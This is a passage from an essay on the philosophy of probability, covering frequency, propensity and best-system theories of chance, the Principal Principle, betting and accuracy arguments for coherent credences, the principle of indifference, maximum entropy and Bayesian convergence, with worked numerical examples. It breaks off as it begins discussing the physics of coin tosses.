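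Vervoort also does without infinite series. He considers it a well-confirmed physical fact that frequencies settle down when people repeat an experiment under the same conditions, typically to within about 1/√n after n trials, or about 0.01 after 10,000 throws of a die. The conditions include the die, the way the hand throws it and the surface it lands on. If someone puts glue on the table and gently tips the die over, the frequencies may be quite different. Vervoort answers Hájek's complaint about imaginary tosses by arguing that such suppositions are common in physics. Textbooks define the electric field at a point by the force that a small charge would experience there.

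The comparison is fair, but it leaves open what in a coin corresponds to the field. When physicists describe how an absent charge would move, they usually think something already present would push it. If something in the coin and the way people toss it would likewise make the frequency settle near 1/2, that seems a better candidate for the probability than the frequency itself.

### Propensities

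Popper had once defended the frequency interpretation. He turned to propensities, or physical tendencies, to make sense of statements in quantum physics about a single atom, such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1,600 years is 1/2". The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed a similar idea in 1910, writing that a die has a "would-be", comparable to a person's habit. Peirce thought of this as a property of the die, while Popper ascribed the propensity to the whole arrangement for throwing it, which explains why glue on the table affects the probabilities.

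Suppose someone throws a loaded die 10,000 times and gets a six in a quarter of the throws, but uses a fair die for three throws in the middle. If the frequency in the whole series determines the probability, each of those three throws had a 1/4 probability of landing on six. On Popper's view the probability was 1/6, because a different set-up produced those throws.

The propensity theory has two versions. In the 1950s Popper held that a propensity is a tendency to produce a certain frequency in the long run. On this view, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. Critics object that this is hardly different from von Mises's theory. Ronald Giere, and Popper in his later work, held that the propensity concerns the single throw. The die then has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three this time.

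The single-throw version gives the radium atom a probability of its own, but it needs some other connection with frequencies. By the law of large numbers, if the throws are independent and each has a probability of 1/6 of landing on three, the frequency of threes in a long series will very probably be close to 1/6. But "very probably" must itself refer to a propensity here, so the theorem only relates the propensities of long series to those of single throws and does not explain what a propensity is.

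Some critics therefore compare propensities to the "dormitive virtue" that a doctor in Molière uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep. Giere preferred to compare them to electric charge. Christopher Hitchcock objects that physicists discovered by experiment that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel, but it is hard to think of an experiment that could show that propensities are never negative, or that the propensities of all possible outcomes add up to 1.

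### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that propensities do not obey the usual rules of probability. His argument relies on Bayes's rule, which can reverse a conditional probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* illustrates the rule with a factory with three engines, but two machines are enough to show the problem.

Machine A makes 60 percent of a factory's items, and 1 percent of these are defective. Machine B makes the other 40 percent, and 2 percent of these are defective. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a defective item came from machine A is

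P(A | defective) = (0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4) = 0.006 / 0.014, or about 43 percent.

Out of 10,000 items, machine A makes 60 defective ones and machine B makes 80, and 60 is 43 percent of 140.

A frequentist can read the 43 percent as the share of defective items that came from machine A, and a subjectivist can read it as the credence of an inspector who picks up a defective item. But a propensity is supposed to be a tendency to bring something about. Machine A has a 1 percent tendency to produce a defective item, but a defective item has no 43 percent tendency to have been made by machine A, because it has already been made and nothing about it now can influence which machine made it.

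Some philosophers have responded by changing the mathematics. James Fetzer and Donald Nute devised a separate calculus for causal tendencies. Aidan Lyon points out that Alfréd Rényi's axioms also do not require every conditional probability to have a reverse. But he adds that they still sometimes imply a conditional probability between two events when neither has any tendency to produce the other.

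A propensity theorist could also keep the usual rules of probability and accept that some ordinary probabilities are not propensities. If it is a matter of chance which machine makes the next item, then the factory has a propensity of 0.6 percent to produce a defective item from machine A, and of 1.4 percent to produce a defective item from any machine. The 43 percent is the ratio of these two propensities, but is not itself a tendency of anything. This seems right, but the inspector then has to understand her 43 percent in another way.

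### Chances from the best summary

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed an objectivist account of probability that does not rely on tendencies. It starts with a theory of what laws of nature are. There are many true summaries of the history of the universe. A good one is simple and *strong*, meaning that it conveys a lot of information. Lewis took the laws of nature to be the theorems of the *best system*, the summary that best balances simplicity and strength. To allow for laws that involve probabilities, he added a third virtue, *fit*. The more probable a summary makes the actual history, the better it fits. Lewis identified objective chances with the probabilities that follow from the laws of the best system.

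Imagine a world in which nothing happens except 1,000 outcomes, each of them a 0 or a 1. There are 503 ones, in no apparent order. Here are four ways to summarise it:

| Summary | Simplicity | Probability of the actual history |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all 1,000 outcomes | Very low | 1 |
| "Every outcome is a 0 or a 1" | Very high | None given |
| "Each outcome independently has a chance of 1/2 of being a 1" | High | 1/2^1000 |
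| "Each outcome independently has a chance of 0.503 of being a 1" | Slightly lower | About 1.018/2^1000 |

The list includes every outcome but doesn't simplify anything, and "every outcome is a 0 or a 1" tells us almost nothing. Setting the chance at 0.503 instead of 1/2 makes the actual history only about 1.8 percent more probable, which is a small gain for a more complicated number. So the chance in this world is plausibly 1/2, even though the frequency is 0.503.

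If there had been 700 ones, a chance of 0.7 would have made the history more than 10^35 times as probable as a chance of 1/2 would, which would have justified the extra complication. If zeros and ones had alternated throughout, a short law would have described the whole history without any chances between 0 and 1. Lewis thought that such chances require an indeterministic world, but Loewer and others apply his method to deterministic worlds.

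The account can give a chance even to a coin tossed only once. Suppose one of the 1,000 outcomes came from an unusually large coin. A separate law for that coin would complicate the summary to cover a single outcome, so the large coin also has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Hájek notes that a rare kind of atom could similarly get its chance of decay from a formula that covers many other kinds.

It is less clear how to weigh simplicity against strength and fit. Lewis worried that the right balance might depend on human psychology, but hoped that nature is "kind" enough for one summary to be best by any reasonable standard. How simple a summary is also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could name the full list of outcomes "T" and summarise the world in one letter. Lewis answered that we must compare summaries in a language whose basic terms refer to natural properties, but many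 empiricists reject the distinction between natural and unnatural properties.

Hoefer accepts the human element and looks for the summary that is best for beings like us. He can therefore recognise chances in the punctuality of trains without needing laws of nature about trains. But Emery required that a chance not depend on what sort of creatures we are, and Hoefer's chances seem not to meet that requirement.

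Hájek's more basic objection is that outcomes can mislead us about chances. In a world with 503 ones, the chance could have been 0.52 all along, and getting slightly fewer ones than expected would not be much of a coincidence. A propensity theorist can allow this, but Lewis has to deny that it is possible, because on his account two worlds with exactly the same history have the same chances.

### The Principal Principle

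In 1980 Lewis had formulated a rule about how chances should guide belief, which he called the *Principal Principle*. Most philosophers accept something close to it, whatever they think chances are. Write ch(A) for the chance of A, and C for the credences of a reasonable person before any evidence has arrived. Then:

C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x.

In words, someone who knows that the chance of A is x, and whose other evidence is E, should have a credence of x in A. This holds only if E is *admissible*, meaning that it contains no information about A except information about A's chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* says that philosophers usually count past events as admissible. If you know that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, seeing it land heads five times should not change your credence that the next toss will land heads. But if a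 reliable time traveller tells you that the next toss will land heads, you should expect heads. This is consistent with the principle because the time traveller's report is inadmissible.

The principle explains why frequencies are evidence about chances. Suppose a coin is tossed 1,000 times, and each toss independently has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Someone who knows this should be more than 99.8 percent confident that between 450 and 550 tosses will land heads. Someone who doesn't know the chance and sees 700 heads should, by Bayes's rule, become much less confident that it was 1/2, unless she was almost certain of it beforehand.

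Lewis also used the principle to argue that chances must obey the rules of probability. A reasonable person who knew all the chances and had no inadmissible evidence would have credences equal to them. Reasonable credences obey the rules, so the chances must too. But Humphreys argued that causal tendencies apparently do not obey them. Hájek suggests that "propensity" may refer to two different things, one that guides credences and another that concerns causes.

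Objectivists also need to explain why the principle is true, since it is not obvious why people should base their beliefs on an unobservable tendency. Lewis's account has an advantage here, because it seems reasonable to base expectations on a good summary of what actually happens. Hájek mentions that Wolfgang Schwarz has offered a proof of the principle for chances of this kind.

### Futures that would change the chances

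But the same account contradicts the principle as it stands. Suppose the world of 1,000 outcomes is half over, with about as many ones as zeros so far, and the chance of a 1 is 1/2. The chance that all the remaining outcomes will be ones is then 1/2^500, which is tiny but greater than zero. If that happened, about three quarters of all outcomes would be ones, including the last 500, and the best summary would no longer give each outcome a chance of 1/2.

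So on Lewis's account, if the chance is 1/2, the remaining outcomes will not all be ones. Anyone who knows the chance, and knows that the account is true, should have a credence of zero in a future where they are all ones. But the Principal Principle requires a credence of 1/2^500. Philosophers call such a future *undermining*.

In 1994 Lewis, Ned Hall and Michael Thau responded by revising the principle. In James Joyce's later formulation, for a person whose evidence concerns only the past and present, it reads

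C(A | the chances are P) = P(A | the chances are P),

where P is a complete assignment of chances. A person who learns that P gives the chances should not simply adopt the value that P assigns to A. She should adopt the value that P assigns to A on the supposition that P gives the chances. On that supposition, the probability that the remaining outcomes are all ones is zero, so the contradiction disappears. For an ordinary event, such as the next outcome alone, the old and new principles give almost exactly the same answer.

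Lewis admitted that if his account is correct, nothing satisfies the original principle perfectly, but he thought that "near enough is good enough" for something to deserve the name of chance. In 1993, John Bigelow, John Collins and Robert Pargetter had argued against accounts like Lewis's using a stricter requirement. They held that an event with a positive chance must be able to happen without that chance having been different. Propensities meet this requirement, since a coin with a propensity of 1/2 to land heads could do so a million times in a row and keep its propensity.

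### Do probabilities depend on a method of prediction?

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that there are no true probabilities in the world to discover. In his view, every probability comes from a *prediction method*, in which someone chooses which features of a situation to take into account and then uses a *predictor*, a rule or model that turns those features into a number.

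This is easy to see with a weather forecast, which depends on particular measurements and a particular computer model. Höltgen thinks it is equally true of a casino. People who give each face of an eight-sided die a probability of 1/8 consider only the symmetry of the die, not the croupier or the table. They do this because they can't predict the throw any better, but that may change. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and they used it successfully in casinos.

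Höltgen's medical example is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. They had presumably classed her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have used other classes, or a different table for the same class. Höltgen doesn't regard this reference-class problem as a problem, because people can choose among methods according to which cases they need to predict well.

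He judges a method by its calibration, which he defines more broadly than usual. Predictions for a set of events are calibrated if they add up to the number of those events that occur. Suppose you lose 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one. On 100 days with a 40 percent forecast, calibration means that it rains on 40. You lose 60 units if you always carry the umbrella and 120 if you never do. On 100 days with a 20 percent forecast, you would lose 80 units by carrying it and 60 by leaving it at home. You can choose the better policy without knowing which days will be wet, whether or not the weather is deterministic.

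Objectivists can accept much of this. Vervoort already defines probabilities relative to conditions, and a fact can be relative to conditions without depending on anyone's beliefs. A train's speed is relative to the ground or to another train, but it is still a fact about the train. Similarly, a roulette number comes up at a certain rate when a croupier spins the wheel in the usual way, and may come up at a different rate when the wheel and ball start at particular speeds. Both rates are facts about roulette wheels. Thorp and Shannon used more information about each spin, but this did not show that the standard odds were wrong for spins in general.

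An objectivist can also ask why any method stays calibrated. Höltgen proves that most large samples from a population have nearly the same average error as the whole population. Past success is therefore some evidence of future success if future cases resemble past ones, but he does not claim to explain why they would. Vervoort argues that people who follow the same experimental procedure find the same probabilities because those probabilities are objective. Höltgen agrees that good methods track structure in what we observe, so the two disagree partly about whether to call that structure probability.

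The disagreement would matter more if some prediction method were objectively the best. Höltgen concedes that if there were such a method, and we counted its predictions as true, his view would be hard to distinguish from Lewis's. The decay of a radium atom may be such a case, since physicists know of nothing that would improve on the probability given by quantum theory's Born rule. A roulette wheel is less promising for the objectivist. If its motion is deterministic, the best predictor is Laplace's demon, who would give every number a probability of either 0 or 1.

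## If probability is a degree of belief, what keeps it from being arbitrary?

Laplace's demon would be certain of the outcome of every roulette spin, but subjectivists are concerned with the degrees of belief of people who know less. The worry is that these people can believe whatever they like. If one person's probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and another's is 0.1, and neither number describes a physical property of the weather, it is hard to see how either person could be mistaken.

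### Belief as a betting price

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs by how people act on them in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar definition in 1937. In simplified form, your credence in an event is p if p dollars is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who would buy a rain ticket for up to 30 cents, and sell one for 30 cents or more, has a credence of 0.3 in rain.

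De Finetti thought that nothing outside people's heads corresponds to such a number. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974), which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces, he wrote in capital letters that probability does not exist, and compared believing in it to believing in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. He devoted his career to probability theory, and was denying only that a coin has a probability in the way that it has a mass.

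Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects to Spiegelhalter's conclusion that it is useful to act as if probability existed. Costa argues that this makes probability a convenient fiction, whereas de Finetti regarded it as the logic that anyone with uncertain beliefs has to follow. Costa and Spiegelhalter agree, though, that numerical probabilities are not features of the world.

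De Finetti did not need Laplace's premise that everything has a cause. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti’s Thought*, describes him as rejecting both determinism and indeterminism.

### The betting argument

Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. By the betting definition, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. The two tickets cost her $1.20. Exactly one will win, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both her credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect the dollar. She avoids a sure loss only if her two credences add up to 1, as the axioms of probability require.

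A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Ramsey noted that anyone whose credences violate the probability axioms is open to one. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against credences that obey the axioms. De Finetti called such credences *coherent*. The argument needs both halves. As Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*, everyone who violates the axioms will eventually die, but that is no reason to obey them, because everyone who obeys them will die too. Likewise, being open to a Dutch book is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them prevents it.

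Clara can refuse the bets, and she may doubt that she will ever meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit her. Hájek compares her situation to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. You can avoid it by never going there, but the bare possibility hardly justifies staying away. He also describes a mirror image of the argument, which he calls the "Czech book". A generous bookmaker could buy both tickets from Clara at 60 cents each, and she would then be sure to gain 20 cents because her credences are incoherent. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how he repairs the original argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person who is offered both tickets at 40 cents each will then take the sure gain too, so incoherence no longer has that advantage.

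Betting prices can also depend on things other than belief. Nau (2001) notes in *De Finetti was Right* that a dollar may be worth more to someone in one outcome than in another. Suppose a farmer thinks rain and drought are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her in a drought. She should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a drought, but only 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it rains. Her prices are coherent, but they don't match her credences, which are 50% for each outcome. A bet can also affect the event it is about. Someone who stakes a fortune on sleeping well tonight may lie awake worrying about it.

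Ramsey avoided some of these problems by doing without money. He began with a proposition that a person does not care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, but doesn't mind whether she gets "Rome if heads, Oslo if tails" or the reverse. Then her credence in heads is 1/2. Ramsey used fifty-fifty gambles like these to place everything she cares about on a scale of *utility*, or desirability, and then used the scale to measure her other credences. If she is indifferent between an outcome worth 7 and a gamble that yields 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.7. Ramsey showed that credences measured in this way obey the axioms if her preferences meet certain consistency conditions. This makes the Dutch book almost unnecessary, but critics ask why everyone's preferences should have to meet those conditions.

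Another objection is that being easy to exploit is a practical fault, whereas incoherence is supposed to be a fault in the beliefs themselves. David Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people who violate the probability axioms. Violating them would then be unwise, but the threat of torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the beliefs.

Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt reply, following Ramsey, that the lost money only illustrates an inconsistency. Clara's pair of tickets is worth exactly one dollar in every case, but she values it at $1 when it is described as a dollar and at $1.20 when it is described as two tickets. Ramsey thought it absurd for a person's choice to "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

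This is a better argument than the one about bookmakers, and it applies even if nobody ever offers Clara a bet. But it still assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, which isn't always true. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour gives him a reason not to bet on her mood. It is hard to see how Clara's bets would interfere with each other in this way. But Christensen also doubts that the fault lies in her preferences. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow seems to have made a mistake about the weather, whatever he wants.

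### The accuracy argument

Another argument for coherence relies only on how close credences are to the truth, not on bets or preferences. The ideal credence is 1 in anything true and 0 in anything false. The usual measure of closeness is the *Brier score*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains as a squared distance from this ideal. It is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its ideal value, so a lower score is better.

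If it rains, Clara's score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. A person with a credence of 0.5 in each outcome scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. Clara can therefore know, before she learns the weather, that her credences are less accurate than that person's.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
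|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

In general, for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible case, while no other set scores better than a coherent one in every case. De Finetti proved an early version of this theorem, and James Joyce based an argument about rational belief on it in 1998.

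Squaring the differences matters to the argument. If we simply added them up, Clara would score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and so would the person with credences of one half, so her incoherence would not worsen her score. Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to reject plain differences, and their usual one is that plain differences reward exaggeration. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.7. Under plain differences, your expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if you report 0.7, but only 0.3 if you report 1. With squares, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, reporting 1 gives 0.30, and no report does better than 0.7. A measure under which stating your real credence gives the best expected score is a *proper scoring rule*. The theorem holds for every continuous measure that gives each coherent set of credences a better expected score, calculated from those credences, than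 any alternative. The Brier score is one such measure.

But this requirement protects only coherent credences from looking second-best when judged by those same credences, and an opponent may ask why incoherent ones don't deserve the same protection. Joyce argues that for every coherent set of credences, there is some possible evidence to which it is the only rational response. If a measure of accuracy made another set look just as good, a person with that evidence could rationally switch, so the original set would not be the only rational response. Hájek has criticised this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it, but it seems to assume much of what someone who doubts that credences must be coherent would question.

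Philosophers also disagree about what accuracy is. Graham Oddie considers people who wonder whether the flag of Suriname has one, two or three stars. It has one. Someone who is certain that it has two seems closer to the truth than someone who divides his credence equally between two and three. But the Brier score gives the first person a larger penalty, 2 rather than 1.5. Ben Levinstein points out that how much a question matters can depend on the answer to another one. A stranger's well-being will matter a great deal to you if you meet and fall in love, and hardly at all if you never meet. If the scoring takes this into account, the argument for coherence no longer works.

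The accuracy argument also doesn't tell Clara which credences to adopt instead. Suppose she has learned from a perfectly reliable source that the chance of rain is 0.6. By the Principal Principle, she should keep her credence in rain at 0.6 and lower her credence in no rain to 0.4. The last row of the table shows that this would make her score worse if it stays dry. Every pair of credences that is certain to beat her present ones has a credence in rain below 0.6, so it conflicts with what she knows. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have asked whether a theory based on accuracy alone can account for the role of evidence. According to Meacham, Pettigrew and Joyce reply that scoring arguments can also justify rules about evidence.

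### What coherence permits

Even if both arguments succeed, they only require that a person's credences be consistent with each other. De Finetti accepted no other restriction, apart from Bayes's rule for updating credences on new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this allows you to be certain that the sentence you are now reading rules the universe, as long as you give zero credence to the possibility that it doesn't.

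Some subjectivists add that nothing possible should get a credence of zero. This rule is meant to keep people open to evidence, but oddly, it makes a credence of 0 in the ruling sentence irrational while allowing a credence of 0.999.

Ramsey did not think coherence was enough. He considered a man who, whenever he sees a yellow toadstool, concludes that it is unwholesome. Ramsey argued that the man's credence that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Probability is still a degree of belief here, but the frequency determines which degree is best. However, people usually need a credence before they know the frequency, and the toadstool also belongs to other classes, as Frank did when he wanted to know his probability of reaching 80.

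Another familiar rule is to defer to experts. If a forecaster you trust gives a probability of 0.1 for rain, you adopt 0.1 too. But we still have to ask where the forecaster got her number.

### The principle of indifference

Laplace's method gives you a starting point when you have no frequencies or experts to rely on. If you know of no reason to favour one of several possibilities over the others, you give them equal probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who did not much like this rule, named it the *principle of indifference*. It works well when you know only that a prize is behind one of three doors. Almost everyone would give each door a probability of 1/3.

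The principle of indifference works badly if the possibilities can be listed in more than one way. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and you know nothing else about it. What is the probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a foot?

- If you are indifferent about the length of the side, the answer is 1/2.
- A side of half a foot means a face of 1/4 of a square foot. If you are indifferent about the area of the face, the answer is 1/4.
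- It also means a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot. If you are indifferent about the volume, the answer is 1/8.

All three descriptions fit the same cube, and you are equally ignorant in each case. Joseph Bertrand published paradoxes of this kind in 1889, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a version of the cube paradox a century later.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring people to assign the same probabilities in any two problems about which they have the same knowledge. This condition leaves only one possible assignment in some problems, but not in the cube factory. Suppose we used the same rule for the length of a side and the area of a face, each between 0 and 1, to find the probability that it is below a given value. A side is shorter than 1/2 exactly when a face has an area below 1/4, so the rule would have to give "below 1/2" and "below 1/4" the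 same probability, leaving none for the values in between. Repeating the argument with volumes and all other powers of the length would rule out every value strictly between 0 and 1.

In practice one would ask how the factory works. If a machine cuts wire to a random length and builds the cubes from it, indifference about length makes sense, but the probability then comes from knowledge of the machine rather than from ignorance.

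A similar example from physics is placing two particles in two boxes. If we treat the particles as distinct, there are four arrangements, and two of them have both particles in the same box, so the probability of sharing a box is 1/2. If only the number in each box matters, there are three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. If a box can hold only one particle, the probability is 0. Photons follow the second way of counting and electrons the third, while no known particle follows the first. We could not have learned this from the principle of indifference alone.

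### The rule of succession

Laplace also used indifference to explain how people learn from experience. Suppose a trial can succeed or fail, and you know nothing about how often it succeeds. If you treat every possible long-run frequency of success between 0 and 1 as equally probable and then observe s successes in n trials, Bayes's rule gives the next trial a probability of success of

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

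This is the *rule of succession*. It works as though you had seen one extra success and one extra failure before you started. With no trials, the probability of success is 1/2. After one success it is 2/3, and after 10,000 sunrises in a row, the probability of another is 10,001/10,002.

Bayesian Programming's *Objectivism versus subjectivism controversy and the “mind projection fallacy”* recounts how critics mocked the rule. The rule gives a boy who has survived 14 years out of 14 a 15/16 probability of surviving the next year, and his 75-year-old grandfather a higher probability, 76/77.

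Subjectivists reply that the rule applies to someone who knows only the number of successes and failures, and everyone knows more than that about old age. Laplace had said much the same about the sunrise, which he thought was far more probable for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. This is a good reply to the joke, but it severely limits the rule, because people rarely know so little about a subject that only the count matters.

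### Maximum entropy and the mind projection fallacy

Jaynes generalised indifference so that it could take account of partial knowledge. He used *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Jaynes's rule is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know. If you know only that a die has six faces, each gets 1/6. If you also know that its throws average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives a one a probability of 0.054 and makes each higher face about 1.45 times as probable as the face before it, up to 0.347 for a six. Giving 1/2 each to four and five would also produce an average of 4.5, but it would rule out ever throwing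 a six, which you have no reason to do.

The rule uses the average well once you have it, but there is no general theory of which facts to use. It also doesn't solve the cube factory problem, because over a continuous range the result depends on whether you measure sides or volumes. Critics think a person who knows nothing should have a range of probabilities, or none at all. Jaynes's supporters answer that any unequal assignment would imply knowledge that the person does not have.

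For Jaynes, these probabilities describe a state of knowledge, so two rational people with the same information should agree on them. He thought many errors in probability theory and quantum physics came from treating one's own thoughts as "realities existing externally in Nature", which he called the *mind projection fallacy*. Everyday grammar encourages this mistake, because "the coin has a probability of 1/2" looks just like "the coin has a diameter of two centimetres". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, restated the point in his essay *Probability is in the Mind*. Just as a blank spot on a map doesn't mean the territory is blank there, being uncertain about a coin doesn't make the coin itself uncertain.

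Jaynes's diagnosis is clearly right about Spiegelhalter's coin once it has landed under his hand, but it doesn't show that there are no objective chances. Our ignorance of when a radium atom will decay doesn't show either that the decay is a matter of chance or that there must be something about the atom we don't know. We could apply Jaynes's diagnosis to the atom only if we already knew that its probability comes from ignorance.

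### Probability as support from evidence

In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes proposed a different way to avoid arbitrariness. In deductive logic, premises either guarantee a conclusion or don't. Keynes thought evidence can also support a conclusion to some degree, and that this degree is a matter of logic, not opinion. Ramsey answered that he could not perceive any such logical relations between evidence and conclusions, and that those who said they could did not agree about them.

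The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate what our degrees of belief should be. If each of three birds is either black or not, there are eight possible combinations. If each combination has a probability of 1/8, seeing that the first bird is black leaves the probability that the third is black at 1/2. Nobody who reasoned like this could learn from experience. Carnap therefore gave equal weight to the four possible *numbers* of black birds, so zero, one, two and three each get 1/4. There are three ways for exactly two birds to be black, and each gets a third of 1/4, which is 1/12. The probability that the first and third birds are both black is then 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and the probability that the first is black is 1/2. So once you have seen that the first bird is black, the probability that the third is black is (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Laplace's rule gives the same answer for one success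 in one trial.

Carnap later admitted that other weightings also allow people to learn. If a trial has k possible outcomes and one of them has occurred s times in n trials, his more general formula gives that outcome a probability of

(s + λ/k) / (n + λ)

on the next trial, where λ is a positive number that measures caution. With two outcomes and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. If seven birds out of ten have been black, λ = 2 gives the next one a probability of 0.67 and λ = 20 gives it 0.57. It is hard to see how logic could choose between 2 and 20. And whatever the value of λ, a law about infinitely many birds, such as "all ravens are black", always keeps a probability of zero, no matter how many black ravens people see.

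Williamson concludes that evidential probabilities are not a matter of logic, but thinks they exist. Detectives, for example, can ask how strongly the clues point to the butler without asking what anybody believes. Williamson takes a person's evidence to be everything the person knows, and starts from an initial distribution that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. He declines to define this distribution further, arguing that science often makes progress with a vague but powerful notion. If he is right, a coherent credence can still be wrong. But two people who disagree about the initial plausibility of a hypothesis cannot use his theory to find out which of them is mistaken.

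### How shared evidence brings people together

Subjectivists who reject all these constraints can still hope that evidence will make the starting point unimportant. Suppose Ines and Tom are about to watch 1,000 tosses of a bent coin. Ines, like Laplace, treats every long-run frequency of heads as equally probable, a prior written as Beta(1,1). Tom strongly suspects that the coin favours heads, and his prior is Beta(10,2). Someone whose prior is Beta(a,b) has a credence of a/(a + b) that the next toss will land heads. Each head she sees adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Tom therefore starts with the credences Ines would have after seeing nine heads and one tail.

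| Tosses seen | Heads | Ines's credence in heads next | Tom's credence in heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.773 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.714 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.702 |

After 1,000 tosses, Ines's credence is 701/1,002 and Tom's is 710/1,012. The two credences differed by 1/3 at the start and now differ by about 0.002. Neither person had to reject their prior as irrational, and a subjectivist can explain the agreement without assuming that the coin has an objective chance.

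The calculation assumes that both of them change their minds by Bayes's rule, which coherence at a single time does not require. David Lewis devised a betting argument for this rule as well. If someone plans to respond to evidence in any other way, a bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money by making some bets with her before the evidence arrives and others afterwards. Christensen is unconvinced, and points out that a bookmaker could also make a certain profit from a husband and wife who disagree. This does not make either of them irrational, and it is not obvious that a person has to agree with her earlier self.

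Even people who follow Bayes's rule don't always converge. If Tom had been certain that the coin was fair, he would have kept a credence of 1/2 through all 1,000 tosses, because the rule cannot raise a credence of zero in the alternatives. A strong prior can have nearly the same effect. With a Beta(10000,10000) prior, his credence would have moved only from 0.500 to 0.510.

Evidence can even move people's beliefs further apart if they disagree about what it means. Suppose Ines and Tom each have a credence of 1/2 that a coin favours heads and 1/2 that it favours tails, and an expert tells them that it favours heads. Ines thinks the expert is right nine times out of ten, while Tom thinks the expert is a prankster who is wrong nine times out of ten. By Bayes's rule, Ines's credence that the coin favours heads rises to 0.9 and Tom's falls to 0.1.

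They would also fail to converge if Tom took seriously the possibility that the coin will behave normally for 1,000 tosses and land tails ever after. Every toss they have seen is as probable on this hypothesis as on the ordinary one, so the evidence can't change how he weighs the two. If he began by thinking them equally probable, he still does, and his credence in heads on toss 1,001 is about half of Ines's. Neither the tosses nor coherence gives her a reason to ignore the possibility.

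## If every coin toss is determined, why do the frequencies hold steady?

Casinos rely on their wheels not suddenly changing their behaviour, as Tom feared the coin might, and they make money. A single-zero roulette wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, and a one-dollar bet on red wins or loses a dollar. If every pocket comes up equally often, the casino keeps 1/37 of the stakes, or about 2.7 cents per dollar. Over a million such bets it can expect to make about $27,000, and will very rarely make less than $24,000 or more than $30,000.

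Steady frequencies are awkward for Laplace. If a probability only measures ignorance, the odds on red describe what the gamblers don't know, which has no effect on where the ball lands. If probabilities are credences, we can use the law of large numbers to work out how confident to be that the frequencies will hold steady, but not to explain why they do. Laplace wrote that constant causes prevail over irregular ones in the long run. But if the exact launch of every ball already settles where it lands, what are the constant causes?

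### The physics of a coin toss

The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a machine that tosses coins. If the machine launches a coin in exactly the same way each time, the coin lands the same way each time, according to Texas Public Radio's *The not so random coin toss* (2004). People toss coins less consistently, so their results vary.

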